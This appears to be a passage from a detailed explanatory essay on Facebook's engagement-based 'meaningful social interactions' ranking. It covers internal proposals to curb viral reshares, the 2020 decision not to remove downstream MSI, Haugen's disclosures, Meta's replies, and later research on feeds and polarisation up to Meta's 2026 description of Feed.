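Facebook's Societal Violence team was trying to solve the same problem in what the company called at-risk countries. Its answer was to use "content-agnostic" levers, which act on how a post travels and ignore what it says. In the *Big Levers* post, the team announced an experiment to find out which of three levers best reduced inflammatory content:

- **A reshare speed limit** would slow down posts that were moving quickly along a chain of reshares.
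- **A reshare depth demotion** would lower posts at a depth of two or more.
- **Removal of downstream share MSI** would extend the civic and health change to all content.

The team wanted these measures for use in crises. It planned to run the test for a month on 4 per cent of users in most of the highest-risk countries, with 3 per cent split across three test conditions and 1 per cent as a control group. The plan excluded the United States, and its wording implies that Facebook ranked the country among those at highest risk.

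Staff gave three reasons for preferring levers of this kind. Fact-checkers and automated classifiers (software that sorts posts into categories) missed a lot in these countries, while a rule about reshares works in any language. Staff also thought such a rule was easier to defend, because it changed "the mechanisms of virality" and did not require the company to judge individual posts. Finally, they had found that these levers had the highest "recall" (the share of harmful posts that a measure catches) in crises such as those in Sri Lanka and Ethiopia.

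Even with high recall, the lever could also slow many harmless posts. During a crisis, an appeal for blood donors may spread quickly through strangers, and a speed limit would slow it just as it would slow a call for revenge. The team may have had such cases in mind, since it planned to measure the effect on "Essential Content" along with misinformation, inflammatory content, MSI and the number of sessions.

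The team already described all three levers as having "proven effects" on misinformation. It claimed proven effects on inflammatory content only for the speed limit and the depth demotion. The evidence for removing downstream MSI came from civic and health posts. The post is dated March, without a year, and contains no results because the team wrote it before the experiment.

### The April 2020 briefing

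Anna Stepanov led a team working on false and divisive content. She briefed Zuckerberg on several proposals to curb it and described the meeting in an internal memo in April 2020. One proposal was to stop boosting posts that long chains of users were likely to reshare. By then Facebook was limiting this downstream boost for civic and health posts, and in a few countries such as Ethiopia and Myanmar. Stepanov's team wanted to remove it for all content, which required Zuckerberg's agreement.

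She told colleagues, "Mark doesn't think we could go broad." She wrote that he was open to testing the approach, but added, "We wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact."

Stepanov wrote these lines after the meeting, and they are not a transcript of what Zuckerberg said. It is unclear from them whether "material" was Zuckerberg's word, or how large a loss would have counted. Hagey and Horwitz wrote in one place that Zuckerberg didn't want to pursue the change if it reduced engagement, and in another that he had "nixed" the broad version. Stepanov's account is milder. He describes doubt about a general launch and permission to test, with a condition attached.

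The condition may still have been close to a refusal. Facebook had tuned its feed to increase MSI, so removing part of that tuning would tend to reduce it. Some improvements also lowered MSI, such as the hospital rumour reaching fewer people and causing fewer arguments. The change to the angry reaction avoided this problem because staff changed what the metric counted. Hagey and Horwitz didn't report how much the downstream change would have reduced MSI, and without that figure it's impossible to say whether Zuckerberg was protecting a large or negligible part of the business.

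Haugen told the Senate more bluntly that Zuckerberg had received a list of "soft interventions", changes that make the platform less viral without removing posts or users, and "chose to not remove downstream MSI in April of 2020". She said he would not remove it even just in countries at risk of violence if doing so had "any impact" on the overall metric.

Haugen's account differs from Stepanov's in two important ways. "Any impact" is a much stricter test than a "material" one. Haugen also described a refusal to act in at-risk countries, which is hard to reconcile with Hagey and Horwitz's report that Facebook was already making changes in some of them. She may have been drawing on other material, since she referred to "minutes" that she had read with Horwitz. She was also speaking spontaneously, and her sentence broke off in the middle. The two accounts agree on the main point, that Facebook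 did not remove downstream MSI from all content in April 2020 and that the expected effect on MSI was a central reason.

### Whether bonuses were the reason

Senator Maria Cantwell asked Haugen whether a lower MSI meant less money, and Haugen agreed. Cantwell pressed her for any other reason, and Haugen said she didn't know for certain. She and Horwitz had read about a hundred pages on how downstream MSI spread hate speech, misinformation and violent content, and had struggled to understand the decision. Their best theory, which she stressed was "just our interpretation", was that employees' bonuses depended on MSI, so a fall in the metric would cost many people their bonuses and some might leave.

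The company came closest to replying in written answers to the Senate Judiciary Committee, where Meta (2023) said that its evaluation of employees "does not turn on any single goal or metric". It said that staff working on its apps had many goals, including safety, engagement and the prevalence of objectionable content, and that it would not consider a team successful if it increased both engagement and problematic content.

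Meta was answering questions from an April 2021 hearing, held before Haugen went public, so it was not responding directly to her. Its answer is consistent with hers, because a bonus can depend on both MSI and other factors. Senator Chris Coons had asked the company to list the metrics it used to set goals and pay for the News Feed team. Meta described the process in general terms but listed no metrics. Coons also asked who decided between engagement goals and integrity goals when they conflicted. Meta replied that safety and security were an important part of how it assessed an app's health.

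Some indirect evidence supports the first half of Haugen's theory. Meaningful interactions were the News Feed team's official goal, and Meta told the Senate that it judged employees partly against their goals for the year, so MSI probably counted towards some people's pay. But that doesn't show that pay explains Zuckerberg's decision. He had chosen the goal himself, and the company credited it with increasing daily use, so he had reason to protect the metric even if it affected no one's bonus.

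Lars Backstrom, the vice president of engineering who oversaw ranking in News Feed, told both newspapers that any optimisation gets exploited in some ways, and that Facebook had an integrity team to find those problems and reduce them as efficiently as possible. The team did win changes, including the civic and health launch and the removal of the angry reaction from the formula. But Backstrom's defence depends on the company using what the team finds. Staff had a remedy for downstream MSI that had worked in early tests, but they could extend it only if it did not materially harm the metric that had helped to cause the problem.

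Backstrom accepted part of the staff's argument. He told Hagey and Horwitz that in 2021 Facebook had begun giving less weight to predicted comments and shares on political posts because the downsides of relying on engagement outweighed the benefits for sensitive subjects such as politics.

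## Publication, Facebook's reply and later evidence, 2021 to 2026

Backstrom gave his defence to Hagey and Horwitz for their article on the ranking change, which the Wall Street Journal published on 15 September 2021 in its Facebook Files series. The source of the leak remained anonymous until 3 October, when Frances Haugen identified herself in *Whistleblower*, a 60 Minutes interview on CBS News.

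Facebook had recruited Haugen in 2019, and she told the programme that she took the job on condition that she could work against misinformation. The company assigned her to its Civic Integrity team, which worked on risks to elections. It broke up the team after the 2020 American election and, by its own account, moved the work to other units. Haugen secretly copied tens of thousands of pages before she left in May 2021.

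In September 2021, Frances Haugen's lawyers filed at least eight complaints with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Because the SEC protects investors, they had to argue that Facebook had misled its shareholders. *Facebook Whistleblower Files Disclosures with SEC* (Hendrix, 2021) quotes their allegation of "material misrepresentations and omissions" on subjects including the company's role in political division. The SEC could decide whether Facebook's public statements matched its internal research without deciding whether the 2018 ranking change had made politics angrier.

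In the interview, Haugen went further than Facebook's researchers had in their report on European parties. The programme quoted their finding that parties felt the change had "forced them to skew negative", which was leading them into more extreme policies. Haugen summarised the parties' complaint as "You are forcing us to take positions that we don't like", and added that the parties knew those positions were bad for society. The passage quoted from the report describes how party staff felt about their messaging and doesn't include that admission.

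### What the leaked documents can show

Haugen's lawyers gave the documents to the regulator, and gave Congress a version with the names of users and junior employees blacked out. Consortiums of American and European news organisations also obtained the documents, which became known as the Facebook Papers. Popular Science reported that academics and smaller outlets then pressed for wider access.

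Gizmodo, one of the outlets with access, began publishing the files in April 2022, after a committee of outside experts had reviewed and redacted them. By June 2023, the release log kept by Cameron and colleagues listed about 180 of the collection's more than 1,300 documents. Cameron and colleagues published three notes from a series called "The Meaningful Social Interactions Metric Revisited" but withheld parts one and three because they contained sensitive information about Meta. People outside the newsrooms and Congress therefore have to rely partly on journalists' descriptions to check how Facebook built the metric.

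Those descriptions are fairly well supported. Metz, reporting for CNN, examined documents on the metric separately from the Journal, and the two accounts agree on nearly all the weights. The files are also good evidence of what staff measured, feared and proposed, because staff wrote them for colleagues and did not expect them to be published.

The leaked documents are weaker evidence of what the company as a whole believed. Many are posts on an internal message board, where any employee could speculate and others could disagree. In Platformer's *The Facebook Papers' missing piece*, a former integrity worker explained how this "posting culture" makes the leak easy to misread. Haugen chose what to copy, and she had worked on the side of the company that looked for harm, so her collection may underrepresent research by teams that thought the ranking was working well. A memo about a meeting,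 such as Stepanov's on the April 2020 briefing, records one participant's understanding of it.

### Facebook's reply

Andy Stone, a Facebook spokesman, replied to the Journal, "Is a ranking change the source of the world's divisions? No." He said research showed that some partisan divisions had been growing for decades before Facebook existed. FOX Business' *Facebook defends 2018 algorithm changes, blames 'partisan divisions' on history* carried a longer statement, in which a spokesperson said the change was meant to encourage conversations between family and friends, and that such contact was better for people's well-being "than the alternative".

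Nick Clegg, Facebook's head of global affairs, made the company's fullest defence in *Our Position on Polarization and Elections*, a memo to staff sent just before Haugen's interview. He wrote that internal and external research on well-being had heavily driven the 2018 change, and that Facebook had refined it since. He argued that American polarisation had begun to rise decades before social media, and that polarisation had fallen in a number of countries where many people use social media while it rose in the United States. He added that divisive posts and misinformation also circulate on services without ranking, such as iMessage and WhatsApp.

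Most of this is a good answer to the claim that Facebook is the main cause of polarisation. If ranking were the main cause, it would be hard to explain why American divisions widened long before Facebook, or why they narrowed in other countries, which Clegg did not name in the memo. But the internal researchers had made a narrower claim, that the 2018 weights gave publishers and parties a reason to post more provocative material. That could be true in a country where polarisation was already rising, or even falling.

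The point about unranked services has the same weakness. Divisive messages can spread on WhatsApp without ranking, but a ranked feed may still spread more of them. People on WhatsApp also forward messages along chains, like the chains of reshares that Facebook's integrity staff most wanted to slow down.

The well-being research gives Facebook an honest reason for wanting more conversation between friends, in addition to its worry about falling engagement. Because the research was about friends, it isn't evidence of how a political party's social media team would respond to the new scoring.

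Clegg came closer to the narrower claim in two places. He correctly said that Facebook had refined the metric, since the company had by then removed the angry reaction from the formula and changed the ranking of civic and health posts. He also wrote that everyone has a "rogue uncle" or an old classmate with extreme views, and conceded that the change "meant you are more likely to come across their posts too". He presented this as an ordinary side effect of seeing more from people one knows. He did not mention the parties' complaints or the staff memos on publishers.

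Clegg also wrote that hate speech made up only about 0.05 per cent of what was on the platform. CBS News had an internal Facebook estimate that the company acted on as little as 3 to 5 per cent of hate. Both figures could be right, because hate speech can be rare and still mostly escape removal. But neither is much evidence about the 2018 incentives, because a party can attack its opponents repeatedly without breaking Facebook's rules on hate speech.

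### The 2020 election experiments

Better evidence on polarisation came in July 2023, when the journals Science and Nature published the first four papers from a partnership between Meta and outside academics. Two of them, both in Science, tested features of Facebook's feed that the leaked documents had made controversial.

*How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment that gave some consenting American users a feed with the newest posts first and left others with the usual ranking. *Reshares on Social Media Amplify Political News* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) reports a companion experiment that removed every reshared post from some users' feeds. Both experiments lasted three months around the 2020 election, and the chronological one ran from 24 September to 23 December. *A Primer on the Meta 2020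 US Election Research Studies* (Iyer, 2023) says that Facebook showed the invitation for the reshares study to 14.6 million people, and that the researchers drew a random set from the 193,880 who consented.

The feeds changed a great deal. The figures below cover only Facebook and come from Iyer and from the research team's own summary, *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study* (NYU Center for Social Media and Politics, 2023).

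| Compared with the usual ranked feed | Newest posts first | No reshares |
|---|---|---|
| Time on Facebook | about 21% less | about 5% less |
| Political content | up 15.2% | down nearly 20% |
| Content from untrustworthy sources | up 68.8% | down 30.6% |
| Polarisation | no significant change | no significant change |

(The summaries compare each group's time with that of the average American user. The first row converts those figures into a comparison with the control group.)

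The share of uncivil posts that people saw also fell by 43 per cent in the chronological feed, from about 3.2 per cent to 1.8 per cent, which fits the staff's worry that ranking favoured quarrels. The reshares result partly supports the data scientists' finding that misinformation was concentrated among reshares. But reshares also carried a lot of reliable news, and participants who stopped seeing them knew less about current events.

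The researchers found that none of this had a significant effect on disagreement over issues or on affective polarisation, which means dislike of people who support the other party. In *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions About Social Media*, Clegg (2023) described the papers as adding to research that finds "little evidence" that key features of Meta's platforms "alone" cause harmful polarisation. That is a fair reading of the attitude results if "alone" is read strictly. The two academics who led the project, Talia Jomini Stroud and Joshua Tucker, were more cautious. They said they didn't know why attitudes had stayed the same, and suggested that three months might be too short, or that the platforms had already been around too long.

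Meta could not block the studies' findings, and the academics had the final say over the text. Michael Wagner, a University of Wisconsin-Madison professor who observed the project, called the studies rigorous but said that Meta had "set the agenda" in ways that affected the researchers' independence.

### The dispute over emergency measures

In *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* (September 2024), Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues pointed out a problem with the chronological experiment. They noted that Meta had introduced 63 emergency "break-glass" changes to its ranking around the election, some of them meant to demote untrustworthy news. The "usual" feed in the experiment therefore contained less untrustworthy news than it normally would have, and the experiment's published paper did not report this.

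Using a separate Meta dataset on links, Bagchi and colleagues estimated that untrustworthy sources' share of news views fell by about 24 per cent in a period overlapping the experiment. Untrustworthy sources supplied 2.6 per cent of the ranked feed and about 4.4 per cent of the chronological one. If the emergency measures lowered the ranked feed's share by 24 per cent throughout the experiment, that share would have been about 3.4 per cent without them. It would still have been smaller than the chronological feed's share, but the gap would have been only a little over half the published one. The two teams defined "untrustworthy" differently and the periods don't match exactly, so this calculation gives only a rough idea of the effect's size.

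Meta told the editor of Science that it had been open about the measures, and Clegg's 2021 memo mentioned that the company had discussed them publicly. According to Courthouse News, Wagner agreed that Facebook had disclosed them but said the research team had not discussed them widely.

Even without the emergency measures, neither experiment could have tested the 2018 change, because neither compared the MSI ranking with the one it replaced. One compared the ranking of late 2020 with an unranked feed, and the other compared it with a ranked feed that had no reshares. By then Facebook had already altered the formula for civic and health posts, and it stopped counting angry reactions at about the time the experiments began.

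The design also does not test the effect the parties had described. If a party posts attacks because they do well with Facebook's users as a whole, moving a sample of volunteers to a different feed gives the party no reason to stop, so the volunteers still see posts written for the ordinary ranking. Testing the incentive would require changing the ranking for a whole country, or at least for most of a party's audience, and then watching what the party posted.

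### What studies of X add

Researchers have since found ways to study ranking without a platform's help, mostly on X, formerly Twitter. For *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (2025), Milli, Carroll and colleagues recruited 806 users in February 2023. They used a browser extension to collect the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement-based ranking would have shown each person, and also collected the ten newest tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then rated all the tweets without knowing which list each came from.

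The ranked political tweets expressed much more anger than the chronological ones, by 0.75 standard deviations. Ranked tweets overall also showed more hostility to the other side (0.24) and left readers feeling worse about it (0.17). People wanted to see the ranked political tweets slightly less than the chronological ones. Twitter's system, like Facebook's, combined predictions of replies, reshares and other responses, so this is good evidence that the kind of ranking Facebook used can favour anger that users don't want. The audit doesn't measure the size of the effect on Facebook, where the weights were different. Milli and colleagues noted that the 2020 Facebook experiments did not cover changes in what people choose to post, and their own audit didn't cover them either.

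*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment on whether hostile posts change how people feel. In the summer before the 2024 election, a browser extension reordered the X feeds of 1,256 Americans for the last seven days of a ten-day study. A language model identified political posts that expressed several kinds of partisan hostility or antidemocratic attitudes, and the extension moved these posts down for some people and added more of them for others.

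People who saw fewer of these posts rated the other party's supporters 2.11 degrees warmer on a 100-point scale than a control group did, and those who saw more rated them 2.48 degrees colder. The team equated each shift with about three years of the long-term rise in American polarisation, though given the margins of error, each effect could be anywhere from almost zero to about twice the estimate. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026) later tested several alternative rankings, which also reduced polarisation, but by only 0.027 standard deviations on average.

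Piccardi and colleagues found that political posts drew more engagement than other posts, but hostile political posts drew no more engagement than moderate ones, which fits the outrage theory less well. Ranking by engagement might therefore promote political posts in general without favouring the most hostile ones. However, X's own ranking had already selected every post in the comparison, and it may have filtered out the moderate posts that people ignored.

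Research on X may also help explain why switching off Facebook's ranking in 2020 had so little effect on attitudes. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) assigned users to a ranked or a chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. People newly switched to the ranked feed became more conservative in their policy priorities and more likely to follow conservative activists. Switching the ranking off had little effect, according to Nature Asia. If Facebook works similarly, participants in 2020 may have kept habits and connections they had formed during almost three years of MSI ranking.

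### Political posts since 2021

Meanwhile, Facebook was changing how it ranked political content. In February 2021 it began showing less of it to some users in four countries. In August it announced wider tests of the change Backstrom had described, and said it was also giving more weight to how likely users were to give negative feedback on a political post. Owen (2021) noted in Nieman Lab that the company was also extending its political content tests to Costa Rica, Sweden, Ireland and Spain, where parties had told Facebook's researchers about their "inescapable cycle" two years earlier.

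Hagey and Horwitz called this similar to the fix that Stepanov's team had proposed in 2020. But it covered only political content, and the announcement concerned the viewer's own likely response. Stepanov's team had wanted to remove the boost for responses further down a chain of reshares.

In late 2021 Facebook went much further and decided to heavily demote content on "sensitive" subjects, whatever its quality, which it tested in the United States and Canada. The Journal later obtained internal documents on the results, which two other newspapers summarised. Engagement with outlets such as CNN and Fox News fell by 40 to 60 per cent while less trustworthy outlets gained, according to the Washington Examiner's *Facebook muted political content despite 'high and inefficient' costs*. Users were less satisfied and gave less through Facebook's fundraising tool. The Washington Times (2023) also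 reported that complaints about misinformation rose. Zuckerberg ended the plan by the end of June 2022.

Facebook kept the milder approach. In July 2022 Meta said that "placing less emphasis on shares and comments" was an effective way to reduce the political content people saw, and that it had now done this worldwide. By Meta's count, politics had fallen from 6 per cent of what people saw in 2020 to 3 per cent. If giving predicted shares and comments less weight reduced politics in the feed, their earlier weight must have been increasing it. This confirmed part of what staff suspected in 2018, although Meta's statement covered the amount of political content, not its tone.

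News publishers lost far more engagement between 2021 and 2024 than they had in 2018. In *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024*, Talaga, Wertz and colleagues (2025) followed 40 American news organisations through more than five million posts. Reactions to news posts fell by 78 per cent, although the organisations did not post less. Reactions to 21 non-news pages, such as those of Walmart and the NFL, rose. One of the researchers, Dominik Batorski, had met Facebook's team in Warsaw.

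Reactions are only an indirect measure of how many people saw a post, but the comparison with other pages makes a general loss of interest in Facebook an unlikely explanation for the decline. Low-quality outlets lost the most, which differs from the Journal's account of the 2021 to 2022 test. That test covered a shorter period and used a harsher demotion.

Zaman and colleagues studied the ranking changes of 2016, 2018 and 2021, and estimated that the 2018 change altered the political share of users' feeds the most. Talaga and colleagues found a different order of importance, but they counted reactions to news posts, so the two findings are compatible.

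In January 2025, after Donald Trump's election, Meta stopped demoting civic content. Reactions to news then rose, especially for low-quality outlets. But the earlier decline in reactions had already begun to reverse around the November election, and the data end on 13 February 2025, so it's hard to separate the effect of the new policy from that of excitement over a change of president.

### How Meta describes Feed in 2026

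Meta's public explanation of Feed now divides posts into "connected content", which comes from friends, groups and followed Pages, and "recommended content", which comes from accounts the user has no link to. The system ranks the connected posts first and then mixes in recommendations and advertisements. Meta doesn't say in the explanation how much of Feed comes from friends, so readers can't use it to check whether the 2018 promise of more from friends and family still holds.

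The ranking draws on more than 100 prediction models. Some reflect lessons learned since 2018, such as models trained on surveys that ask whether a post was "worth your time". Others resemble the original MSI design. Meta still predicts how likely a user is to "meaningfully interact" with a post through some mix of comments, reactions, reshares and viewing time. One of the models it uses most often predicts how many more comments or replies a post will get if the user comments on it or shares it.

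That closely resembles downstream MSI, the component that integrity staff had tried to remove. Meta doesn't publish the weights, so the prediction may count for much less than it did in 2020. The company also doesn't say whether the prediction applies to political posts, only that it continues to "test and refine" how it shows them.
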